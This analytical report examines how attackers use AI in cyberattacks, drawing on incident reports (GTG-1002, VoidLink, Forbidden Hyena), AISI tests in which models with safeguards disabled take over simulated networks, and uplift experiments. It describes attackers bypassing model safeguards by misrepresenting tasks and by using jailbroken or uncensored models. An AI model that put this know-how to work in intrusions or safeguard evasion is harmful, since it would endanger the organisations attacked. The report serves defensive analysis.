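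ebizLatam's *Kaspersky detecta robo de datos en redes educativas* (2026) reports that the attackers stole data from the educational networks in less than 60 minutes. In Anthropic's example from GTG-1002, Claude took two to six hours just to extract the contents of a database. The two cases may have involved very different amounts of data, so this doesn't show that CyberStrikeAI is faster. A person could still have been in charge of the faster attack, because GTG-1002's operators needed only two to ten minutes to review a vulnerability and approve its use, and several such reviews would fit into an hour.

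Somebody also had to install the framework and direct it at a victim. Records from a victim's network can show when each step happened and often which tool the attackers used. They are much less useful for determining whether a person had just approved the step, because that decision happens on the attackers' side. The Aurora investigators had an advantage because they could read some of the operator's own material.

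The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an even faster case, which Microsoft found. Attackers linked to CyberStrikeAI got into an internet provider, gained access to subscriber records and planted web shells on three servers within 13 minutes. A web shell is a small hidden program that lets an attacker control a server through the web. Thirteen minutes is little time for a person to type every command, but an ordinary script could also explain the speed, as it could for GTG-1002's rapid requests.

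The number of agents is also a poor measure of AI's share of an attack. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers security company TrendAI's analysis of three campaigns, in which some of the activity was autonomous and some was only AI-assisted. A framework can divide a job among 44 agents or give it to one, and the amount of work left for people may be the same.

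The clearest report of AI acting alone comes from Amazon. *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation* (Paganini, 2026) describes attacks on universities in which agents found a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The agents used it to gain root access, or full control of a machine, without human guidance. With GTG-1002, by contrast, Claude had to wait for a person to approve the break-in.

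This is strong evidence that AI can now handle one of the hardest parts of a real attack unaided, but weaker evidence that it can carry out a complete attack. After gaining full control of a machine, an attacker may still have to find the important data, take it and profit from it. A person, rather than the AI, may also have chosen to attack universities.

Amazon's case also seems unusual. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports on a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) three days after Paganini's article. The NCSC said the attacks it was seeing exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave typical attackers no new capability. It thought the frameworks mainly made attacks faster, cheaper, larger and more persistent. ARTEX, which was getting the most attention at the time, was reportedly involved in an attack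 on the European Commission. If the NCSC is right, agents in most of these incidents are doing work that people already knew how to do, but this still matters to companies that used to be too small to be worth a human attacker's time.

### State-aligned groups in Russia

F6, another Russian security company, reported in October that at least nine state-aligned groups had used AI tools in targeted attacks on Russian companies during 2026. CNews' *Гибридный заход* (roughly "a hybrid approach", 2026) names GOFFEE, PhantomCore, Rezet, Mythic Likho, HeartlessSoul and Eagle Werewolf among them. Security companies call such groups advanced persistent threats (APTs) because they tend to be capable and to pursue the same targets for a long time.

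F6 calls the attacks hybrid, meaning that people run the operation and use AI as a tool at various stages. Katerina Mitrokotsa used the same word for GTG-1002. The term covers both a group that asks a chatbot to fix a script and one that approves five decisions while an agent does everything else, so F6's description doesn't establish how people and AI divided the work.

The count of nine is similarly limited because it counts groups rather than attacks, so a group that used AI once counts as much as one that used it every day. F6 presumably also relies on the traces attackers leave behind, which, as in the Forbidden Hyena case, can reveal AI-written code but seldom any planning with a chatbot. More groups are therefore likely to be using AI than F6 counted, and they may be using it more heavily than F6 could see.

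Even so, F6's finding makes it less likely that attackers in Russia routinely hand most of an attack to AI. State-aligned groups generally have more money and time than ordinary criminals, so they should find it easier to build or adapt scaffolding. They may also have more reason to keep control. A spy who has spent months getting into a ministry could lose that access if an AI agent made a mistake that defenders noticed, whereas a criminal with 500 possible victims can lose some and still have others to attack.

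### What AI can do in a test

Evidence from real attacks depends on what people have chosen to do with AI and what investigators happened to find, so tests measure more directly what the models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, runs some of the most demanding tests. It builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and lets a model try to take them over without help.

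In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If every step had been equally hard and the model had only one try at each, it would have needed to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to finish three times in ten (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30).

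AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve runs is a small number, but luck is an unlikely explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's result, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 only about one time in twenty. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours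 and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026), in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in the public versions.
- No security team was watching. At a well-defended company, somebody might notice an intruder within five hours and disconnect the machines it was using.
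- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The safeguards are an obstacle, but attackers have got past similar ones. GTG-1002 misrepresented the purpose of the tasks it gave Claude, and Aurora's operator used Claude Sonnet in attacks for about six weeks. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and it later found smaller gaps. It cautioned that these findings don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If open models kept catching up at the earlier pace, attackers could have one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, with no working safeguards, sometime in 2027.

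How much the missing defenders matter depends on the victim. A bank with a monitoring centre would be much harder to attack than Zero Energy in this respect. The furniture maker probably has nobody watching its network at night, so an agent that needed five and a half hours could start after the staff went home and finish before they came back. Its network is probably also weaker than Zero Energy, which is hardened.

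The extra starting access is harder to judge. AISI's ranges generally begin after an attacker has gained initial access, so they leave out the step in which the accountant opens the invoice. Aurora's operator also used Cursor after gaining initial access, so the test resembles a real way of working. But because of the error, nobody knows how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

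Other tests also suggest that the models are still unreliable. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Although GPT-6 Astra beat Zero Energy in every completed run, its average success rate was 59% on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 27%. On challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

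### Is full automation still out of reach?

In June 2026, Bi.Zone concluded that cyberattacks could not yet be fully automated. At the time, the best AI result on AISI's networks was three successes in ten attempts against a small, weakly defended network. Bi.Zone based its conclusion largely on criminals' forum posts, and the conclusion was reasonable for those criminals. Positive Technologies had reached a similar conclusion about that spring's models.

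Bi.Zone's assessment was out of date for the best models by December. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network without human help, at least when it starts with some access and nobody is trying to stop it. Amazon's investigation suggests that agents can also find an unknown vulnerability in the real world and use it to gain control of a machine. These abilities cover much of the technical work that Bi.Zone thought still needed a person.

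It is still unclear whether AI can carry out every stage of a single real attack, from choosing a victim and getting in to avoiding a security team and collecting a ransom. Neither Zero Energy nor Amazon's case shows that it can. Aurora's operator obtained access before using the agent, and people still ran the operations in F6's cases.

That could change quickly, because attackers don't need to rebuild their tools each time a better model appears. Aurora's operator used a version of Claude Sonnet that Anthropic released in 2025. In a program like Cursor, a user can switch to a newer model by changing a setting. The NCSC has already seen attackers combine the free frameworks with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

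## Can AI make up for what an attacker does not know?

Free attack frameworks are most worrying if they let people who otherwise couldn't break into networks do so. Skulkin's two statements on this seem to contradict each other. In January 2026, Skulkin told TASS that AI mainly made up for gaps in the attackers' knowledge. In June, after Bi.Zone had tested popular uncensored models, Skulkin said "they cannot compensate for the lack of technical expertise among novice attackers."

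The statements are compatible if the January remark meant that attackers tried to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. But it could also mean that AI supplied the missing knowledge, which would make the statements harder to reconcile.

They may also concern different people. Suppose one member of the furniture gang has spent years moving through company networks but never learned to program. This person knows what a program should do and can notice and describe faults, so needs AI only to write the code. A beginner can't program or tell a good result from a bad one. In June, Skulkin was commenting on beginners, but also said that uncensored models could help experienced attackers get through routine development faster.

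In June Bi.Zone concluded, more broadly than Skulkin, that even the most advanced models couldn't make up for a lack of technical skill. That doesn't fit well with the January remark or with a February 2025 report by www1.ru, in which Bi.Zone's experts attributed a rise in reconnaissance attacks on Russian websites to AI tools that required no deep technical knowledge. Reconnaissance is one of the easier stages of an attack, so AI could replace knowledge there and still fail to do so later. Skulkin's narrower statement is therefore easier to defend.

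### What attackers discuss on forums

Skulkin's June comment accompanied the *Dark AI* research, which CNews covered on 5 June and Bi.Zone published in English on 23 June. Bi.Zone had seen only isolated posts about AI on criminal forums before 2025, but by mid-2026 at least seven forums had threads about using AI to prepare and carry out attacks.

More than 77% of the 7,400 posts were about getting public models to ignore their restrictions. This appeals to people with little skill because it seems to offer quick results, but Bi.Zone found it ineffective. The resulting code usually contained errors and didn't run, though a skilled attacker could combine the usable fragments into a working program.

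These discussions surged in December 2025 and January 2026, after several AI companies released major models. Skulkin spoke to TASS during the same period. Bi.Zone's analysts were probably reading many posts by people who wanted AI to do their work for them, and this may have influenced the January remark.

Another 22% of the posts, about 1,600, were about uncensored models. Roughly 70% of these products were open-source models trained further to produce malicious content. The other 30% were public models with ready-made instructions for avoiding restrictions, so they were probably no more capable than the public models themselves. Some products were free and others cost between $6 and $990 a month. Developers also advertised for specialists to train models on malware and detailed descriptions of exploits, which suggests they found the existing models inadequate.

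Only about 1% of the posts, or roughly 75, dealt with using AI throughout an attack. Bi.Zone thought AI could speed up the initial choice of targets, turn descriptions of exploits into working code, and write personalised phishing messages.

The forums also carried advertisements for malware written with AI. This malware often looked complex but did little, and sellers were starting to advertise that their code was written by people. This is useful evidence, because buyers lose money if malware doesn't work. However, people who write malware by hand have a reason to criticize their competitors.

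Forum posts can't show how many attacks involved AI or how many of those succeeded. They could also make AI look less useful than it is, because people who can't get a model to do what they want may ask for help repeatedly, while those who get a working program have little reason to post. Capable groups also have good reasons to keep their methods secret, so the 1% is weak evidence that few attackers try to use AI for a whole attack. Some attackers are presumably benefiting from AI, since Bi.Zone counted 93% more AI-assisted targeted attacks in 2025 than in 2024.

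### Broken scripts and broken chains

When Bi.Zone tested the most popular uncensored models, none produced a tool that was ready to use. The worst scripts didn't run, and even the best, which had a solid overall design, had critical parts that were broken or only partly worked.

"Ready to use" is a strict standard, because a script can fail it with only one broken part. As Skulkin's comment suggests, such a script could still save an expert time but be useless to a novice. The expert might repair it in an hour, while the novice might not know which part had failed. But Bi.Zone's summary doesn't name the models, describe the tasks or give a success rate, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to other models.

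It is also unclear whether the models could run and correct their own code, as the agent in the Aurora case did.

Bi.Zone also examined products that promise to automate a complete attack. Most of them build on open-source platforms for penetration testing, the authorised search for ways into an organisation's systems. Bi.Zone accepted that such platforms, combined with specialised frameworks, can automate work from reconnaissance to the steps that follow a break-in. They also generate a step-by-step plan, but it isn't always feasible. The operator then has to interpret the output and move the attack to its next stage by hand. If the operator doesn't know how, the attack will probably stop there.

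In an experiment described in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one participant's AI reported that it had tried every route without success. The participant told it to search more widely, and the AI then got into the internal network. Another participant's AI also reported that no good options remained, and that participant believed it and stopped. Both took part as penetration testers, so a complete beginner would probably find it even harder to know when to keep going.

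### What attackers' own records reveal

Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence arm of the American technology company Cisco, had more direct evidence than forum posts. Programs such as Claude Code and Cursor store users' requests on the computer where they run. In 2026 Talos analysed such records that attackers had left behind. Some attackers left long conversations with the AI, and others left only instruction files and the resulting software.

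Talos describes the collection as significant but doesn't say how many attackers it covers, and it chose its examples to show a range. The study can therefore show what some attackers achieved, but not how often similar attackers succeed.

Its main conclusion was that attackers' existing skill largely determined how much they could do with AI. The models' safeguards gave little protection in most cases, so refusals probably don't explain the difference.

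An attacker who understood little about programming had AI build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions that could take part in such attacks, but had trouble getting the machines to connect, could give only basic instructions for fixing the tool, and had to keep persuading the model to continue. AI made up for enough missing knowledge to produce a basic tool, which is more than Skulkin's June comment would suggest, but the attacker struggled to maintain it.

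Another attacker knew a lot about sending bulk email but much less about software. AI built and ran most of a platform meant to handle tens of millions of addresses. The platform had constant faults, and one of its reports listed all 2,050 messages sent as delivered. The attacker knew enough about email to find such numbers suspicious and told the AI to look for the cause. This attacker resembles the furniture gang's network expert, who can't program but can recognise a bad result.

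The most capable operators used a framework called Hephaestus. It ran several campaigns over months and could go from reconnaissance to lasting access without human action. Talos found that the operators had compromised a series of victims, mainly in Southeast Asia. This is evidence against Bi.Zone's view that AI couldn't yet carry out an attack autonomously. But people had built a lot of knowledge into the framework beforehand, including 15 playbooks for different stages and more than a dozen specialised agent roles.

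Talos also found an uncensored model doing better than Bi.Zone's tests would suggest. A Spanish-speaking attacker first guided the model as it searched for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. An agent then worked through a list of targets by itself. It copied at least one app's database, which held details of more than 1,300 users.

Talos judged attackers' skill partly from their requests and the quality of their software. If AI wrote faulty code for someone, that person could look less skilled, which would exaggerate the link between skill and success. Other evidence, such as attackers asking very basic questions, avoids this problem. Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between technical skill and risk, but their risk scores included possible harm, while Talos paid more attention to how well the attackers' tools worked.

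### Can a beginner reach a basic level?

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. An experiment can measure it by giving AI to only some of the participants. The largest such study of beginners is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation.

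Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted exercises that included three complete attack chains. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

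Most of these differences were not statistically significant. If each group had 40 novices, for example, a gap of 18 points would be about seven people, which chance could plausibly produce. The study therefore doesn't prove that AI helped novices more, but it doesn't rule out a useful effect.

AI helped most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues thought that it had given novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every later step. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

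A large contest in November 2025 showed a similar pattern. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 120 teams that used AI agents with the 958 that didn't. Among teams that attempted a challenge, 73% of those with AI solved at least one, compared with 46% of those without. The success rate on the average challenge was 3.2 times as high with AI, but only about 1.7 times as high when counting only teams that solved something. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from helping teams get started. However, the organisers didn't assign AI at random, and teams willing to set up an agent may have been more committed from the start. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training.

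The RAND result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no one in the earlier study had solved in up to eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened mainly when a program got stuck.

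RAND published this result two days after Bi.Zone's English release. The result is strong evidence against the company's claim that even the most advanced models couldn't make up for missing skills, but it doesn't refute Skulkin's narrower comment, because RAND tested a commercial agent and Skulkin was talking about popular uncensored models.

However, the new test had no novices. Experienced researchers ran the agent, and a beginner might not notice that a program was stuck. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target. The exercises also had no defenders, and a beginner attacking a real company might do something that reveals the attack.

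Attackers who don't understand what an AI agent is doing may still be able to get better results by paying for more computing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Letting a model process ten times as much text during an attack improved its performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to get this benefit. Newer models also did better than older ones with the same text limit.

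### Can a competent attacker cover an unfamiliar area?

The evidence is stronger for people who already know something about security. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), by Basque, Doria and colleagues, tested 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering, the work of figuring out what a program does without its source code. Each person studied two programs of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without. The researchers scored the participants' written explanations and divided each score by the time taken.

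AI raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of the experts. The experts gained very little. However, the novices already had about two years of reverse engineering experience on average, so they were closer to the furniture gang's network expert than to a complete beginner.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old. *LLMs have reshaped how we think about decompilation and collaboration*, a post on the website of the reverse-engineering company Hex-Rays, reports early experiments in which a single coding agent could fully reverse engineer most programs found on a system. If so, a competent attacker with little experience of reverse engineering could now give AI much more of the job. AI also helps people with unfamiliar defensive work. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), participants got significantly better at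 detecting intrusions in network data they had little experience with.

Yu and colleagues ran a test closer to a real attack. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs by their experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair could use Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other had no language model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in a copy of the same network, which they hadn't seen before.

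| Result | With AI | Without AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached internal systems | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | No |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. But a score can mislead. The agent working alone (last column) found more weaknesses than the average participant in either group but never got beyond the outer part of the network. It kept working on one website. When a participant's AI stalled on the same site, the participant moved the AI to a more promising target and got in.

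Participants intervened 1,131 times, and in almost half of those cases they told the AI what to do next. The AI did much of the technical work, while people judged where to use it. This supports the idea that AI can fill gaps in someone's knowledge if they have enough general knowledge to direct it.

Stronger models may need less human help. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest network without help, although it began with some access. The agent in Yu's experiment had to get its first access by itself, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, a single failed run with one model doesn't establish that attacks in general need an experienced person.

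Another contest report, Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*, gives weaker evidence. Two teams solved every challenge in the company's main business contest in 2024, three in 2025, and 15 in 2026. To solve them all, a team has to handle every subject in the contest, including any its members don't know well. AI is a likely reason for the jump, but the number and mix of challenges also changed.

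### Do experts mainly work faster?

In the November 2025 contest, AI helped the best teams more with speed than with the range of problems they could solve. Among the top 5%, teams with AI were about 4.1 times as fast as those without it, but their success rate was only 1.69 times as high. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. The top 5% of AI-assisted teams may have included only about six teams, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

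The British security company Sophos found the same effect in a real attack. Its report *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* ("AI Security 2026") describes an attacker who, in May 2026, had about 12 agents develop malware and test it against three brands of security software. The agents produced around 80 modules and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. According to Sophos, they did in days what would have taken weeks by hand, though the methods weren't new. The attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data.

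AI doesn't speed up every expert task. Basque and colleagues found almost no overall improvement among their experts, some of whom lost time on vulnerabilities that the AI had made up. In Yu's experiment, a participant without AI got the highest score. Two people in the group without AI got into the internal network through a gateway that none of the AI-assisted participants exploited. Of the 13 participants who got in with AI, 12 used the same entry point. An expert who relies too heavily on AI might therefore miss a route that it doesn't suggest.

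Some practitioners still think AI helps novices the most. In Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, Vakaris Noreika of Nord Security argues that they benefit more because they start from nothing. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, and it depends on what counts as a gain. A beginner who goes from no victims to one has improved enormously, but an expert who goes from ten to 40 has added 30 times as many victims.

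Experts can also pass their knowledge on through software. Talos expects private frameworks like Hephaestus to spread, partly because agents can analyse the records of past attacks and improve the code. A beginner who obtained one might not need to know how to design an attack.

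## Does AI leave traces that are easy to detect?

Skulkin told TASS that the AI left easily detectable traces. This could mean that analysts can tell when attackers have used AI, or that defenders can spot an attack that involves it. The furniture maker would care much more about spotting the attack. Once a gang has encrypted the company's designs and order book, learning that a chatbot wrote the scripts does little to help the company.

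Traces of AI in a program don't necessarily make an attack easy to detect. In early 2026 the ransomware group Hive0163 attacked a victim with Slopoly, a malicious program that IBM considers likely AI-generated. The signs included clear variable names and detailed comments, according to VPN Central's *IBM finds ‘Slopoly,’ likely AI-generated malware linked to Hive0163 ransomware attack*, and IBM thought the program technically mediocre. It still gave the attackers access to a compromised server for more than a week, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. An attack can also be easy to detect without any AI, since a gang that writes all its own code can set off an alarm within minutes by trying thousands of passwords.

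### Forbidden Hyena's scripts

Bi.Zone's most detailed published example of AI traces is the Forbidden Hyena case. The company announced it in March 2026, but *Forbidden Hyena adopts BlackReaperRAT in AI‑powered campaigns* dates the activity to December 2025 and January 2026. Skulkin spoke to TASS during that period and may already have known about the case.

The hacktivists sent out archive files containing a hidden loader. When a victim ran it, the loader opened a harmless-looking document and installed BlackReaperRAT, a previously unknown program for controlling a computer remotely. The program read its commands from the description of a Telegram channel. The group also had Milkyway, a modified version of the Blackout Locker ransomware, for demanding ransoms. Bi.Zone saw this as part of a wider shift towards extortion among hacktivists. The share of attacks driven by ideology fell from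 20% in the first half of 2025 to 12% in the second.

The three scripts that Bi.Zone attributed to AI did supporting tasks, such as installing AnyDesk, an ordinary remote-control program. Bi.Zone did not attribute BlackReaperRAT or the ransomware to AI.

The company gave four reasons for thinking that AI wrote the scripts:

- They contained debug strings, which are messages that help a programmer follow what a program is doing.
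- They had many detailed comments, or notes for human readers that the computer ignores.
- Their variables had readable names.
- Nobody had obfuscated them.

In its news item, Bi.Zone calls the scripts "obviously generated by AI". In its technical report, it is more cautious and uses "presumably" for each file. The report also adds two files to the list: a script that installs programming software and a program that gives the attackers a remote command line.

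### How much is each sign worth?

A sign is strong evidence of AI if it is common in AI-written code and rare in malware written by people. Some research supports debug strings as a sign of AI. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code by human developers with code by three language models and found that the models were more likely to leave in debugging material. But people also add debug messages while testing a program, and sometimes forget to remove them.

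Some code comments suggest AI use because of what they explain. *Illuminating VoidLink*, by Elastic Security Labs, describes a comment in another piece of malware explaining that a three-line loop performs decryption. An experienced programmer would be unlikely to bother writing that. The number of comments is weaker evidence, because research code often contains extensive explanations too, as Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) note in *AICD Bench*.

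Readable names are probably the weakest sign, since programming courses teach them and anyone who shares code with colleagues has a reason to use them.

The lack of obfuscation is also weak evidence. The same server held several obfuscated tools, so the hacktivists could disguise code and may not have thought these small scripts were worth disguising. AI can also obfuscate code, and nearly two thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study of banned users had Claude do it.

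The four signs are more convincing together, but they aren't independent, since a tidy programmer who comments every step is also likely to choose readable names. But Bi.Zone's analysts know what hacktivists' scripts normally look like and may have had reasons they didn't publish. AI probably wrote the scripts, but the published evidence supports "presumably" better than "obviously".

Skulkin also concluded from the scripts that the AI tools available to attackers were primitive, which doesn't follow. Ordinary programmers want comments and readable names, so even a capable coding assistant is likely to supply them.

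Studies disagree on how well people recognise AI-written code. In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024), programmers judging Python code were right 50% of the time and those judging Java 49.75%, no better than guessing. They took about 59% of the ChatGPT code for human work and about 42% of the human code for ChatGPT's. In *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* (Yeadon, Testrow and Peach, 2024), three people marking physics coding assignments did much better, with 85.3% accuracy. They saw many answers to the same assignments, which probably made unusual ones stand out.

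A malware analyst who has followed one group for a year may be in a similar position to those markers, while an analyst looking at an unknown group's code has less to compare it with. Both studies also used models that are now old.

### VoidLink

VoidLink is malware for the Linux servers that run many cloud services. It can steal credentials, hide its own activity and load more than 30 additional modules. In its first report, on 13 January 2026, Check Point Research said the developers were highly skilled in several programming languages. The company initially thought a coordinated team had built VoidLink over months.

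A week later, Check Point Research published *VoidLink* (2026), a very different account in which the code's likely author is one person directing an AI agent. The developer had left a directory open on a server, and in it the researchers found source code, plans and files that the coding assistant TRAE had saved automatically. The plans described 30 weeks of work by three teams, but the teams did not exist. A test file showed that VoidLink was already working a week after the project began and had more than 88,000 lines of code. When the researchers gave the recovered specifications to a model in TRAE, it began producing similar code.

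Sysdig suspected from VoidLink's code that AI had helped write it. Its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published four days before Check Point's second report, put the probability of AI assistance at 70 to 80%, citing debug messages in exactly the same format throughout, suspiciously uniform version numbers, and the placeholder name "John Doe". Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes the AI's involvement as invisible until the developer's security mistake, which was true for Check Point but not for Sysdig.

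Sysdig's percentage was the chance that AI had helped at all, not AI's share of the work. Its analysts seem to have underestimated that share. They thought a skilled developer had designed VoidLink and used AI to speed up routine parts, but Check Point concluded from the leaked files that AI had written almost all of it. Even when code shows that AI took part, it may be a poor guide to whether AI did 20% of the work or 90%.

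Analysts later found more signs of AI use. *VoidLink*, Downing's analysis for the security company Ontinue, describes a start-up routine with two phases numbered 5 and none numbered 7. Downing suggests that a model wrote the parts in response to separate requests, with little human review. Elastic obtained leaked source code, which analysts rarely have, and found ten successive versions of one component, some with comments that read like model output comparing different approaches. Elastic also saw signs of human work, including real server addresses and evidence of testing on actual systems.

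These signs are real, but they are easier to find once somebody has established that AI was involved. Malware can also contain crude traces of AI and still be sophisticated. Downing considered VoidLink technically capable, and Cisco Talos called it "defense contractor grade".

How easily defenders could detect VoidLink is a separate question from whether AI leaves traces. The malware looks for security products on a computer and adjusts its behaviour when it finds them. Sysdig, which sells software that monitors programs as they run, says such software can still detect VoidLink, because running a program only in memory and loading hidden components both produce recognisable activity. Elastic recommends comparing different lists of what a computer is doing, since a program that appears in one list but not another may be hidden.

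These methods don't depend on who wrote the code, but victims may not use them. Talos knows of several VoidLink victims dating back to September 2025, about four months before Check Point's first report, and thinks the earliest attacks used a previous version. It couldn't rule out that some of the activity was authorised testing.

Talos also found that the group using VoidLink did not seem to use AI tools during the break-ins, so a victim looking for signs of an AI agent acting on its network would have found none, even though an AI had written the malware.

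### Why recognised cases look crude

VoidLink was almost recorded as the work of a human team. Other attacks where nobody recognises the use of AI can distort an analyst's view of what AI-assisted attacks are like.

To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 AI-assisted attacks. In 40 of them, the attackers use the AI's code without editing it, and analysts recognise AI in 36 of those. In the other 60, the attackers edit the code, and analysts recognise AI in only 3.

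| | Attacks | AI recognised | AI not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited AI code | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Edited AI code | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| Total | 100 | 39 | 61 |

Of the 39 attacks in the analysts' files, 36 (92%) contain unedited AI code. The analysts could honestly report that attackers who use AI nearly always leave obvious traces, although most of the attackers in the example left no obvious traces.

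Collecting more cases wouldn't fix this, because with 1,000 attacks in the same proportions, the share would still be 92%. The share would fall if the analysts got better at recognising edited code. If they recognised 30 of the 60 edited cases instead of 3, unedited code would make up 36 of 66 recognised cases, or 55%.

The example shows that Skulkin's experience is weak evidence for the claim, because analysts mostly recognise AI by the obvious traces it leaves. Bi.Zone could have seen the same cases whether such traces were typical or rare. The example can't show that Skulkin was wrong, because nobody knows the real numbers.

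Check Point raised the same concern after VoidLink, asking how many other sophisticated malware programs people had built with AI without leaving evidence. It now advises analysts to assume that AI was involved even when they see no sign of it. This could keep them from dismissing the possibility too early, but they can't use the assumption to count AI-assisted attacks, since every attack would qualify.

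Records of what attackers asked an AI to do are better evidence, because they don't depend on how the finished code looks. But investigators often find these records only because an attacker was careless, as with VoidLink, so they probably underrepresent careful attackers.

### Can software recognise AI-written code?

Software might find traces that people miss. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI-generated code was statistically closer to other AI-generated code than to human code in every programming language tested, whichever model had written it. The models' functions also had roughly half as many lines as people's.

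A real difference between AI-written and human-written code as groups doesn't guarantee that a detector will classify a single script correctly. Researchers usually measure detectors with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score is high only if most of the code a detector flags is AI-written and the detector finds most of the AI-written code. Many tests, including the one by Orel and colleagues, calculate the score separately for AI code and human code and average the two.

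Orel and colleagues assembled two million code samples, including AI-written code from 77 models. They trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in three languages. The detectors scored an average of 0.63 on puzzles in those languages, 0.42 on puzzles in other languages, and only 0.20 on other kinds of software in the original three languages. Random guessing would have scored about 0.46 on the test as a whole.

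The detectors all mistook certain human-written samples for AI code, but each AI-written sample was recognized by at least one detector. The researchers found nothing typical of AI in the misjudged human samples, which were unlike the human code the detectors had been trained on.

Specialised systems have since done better. In the research contest SemEval-2026 Task 13, teams had half a million training samples and had to judge code in unfamiliar languages and from unfamiliar kinds of software (*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026). In *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) report that their entry scored 0.789, compared with 0.305 for a standard model.

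Even a fairly good detector can produce many false accusations. The system in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) mistook 24% of human-written code for AI-generated code. Its developers consider human review essential before any important decision.

Suppose a security company ran a detector with that error rate on 1,000 malicious scripts, ten of them written by AI. The detector would wrongly flag about 238 of the 990 human-written scripts. Even if it also flagged all ten AI-written scripts, only about 4% of the flagged scripts would be AI's work. That share would be even lower if AI-written scripts were rarer. An analyst who relies on readable names and comments faces the same problem, though nobody has measured how often Bi.Zone's analysts are wrong.

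These tests used ordinary software, and malware may be different enough to cause more errors. A detector trained on malware might do better.

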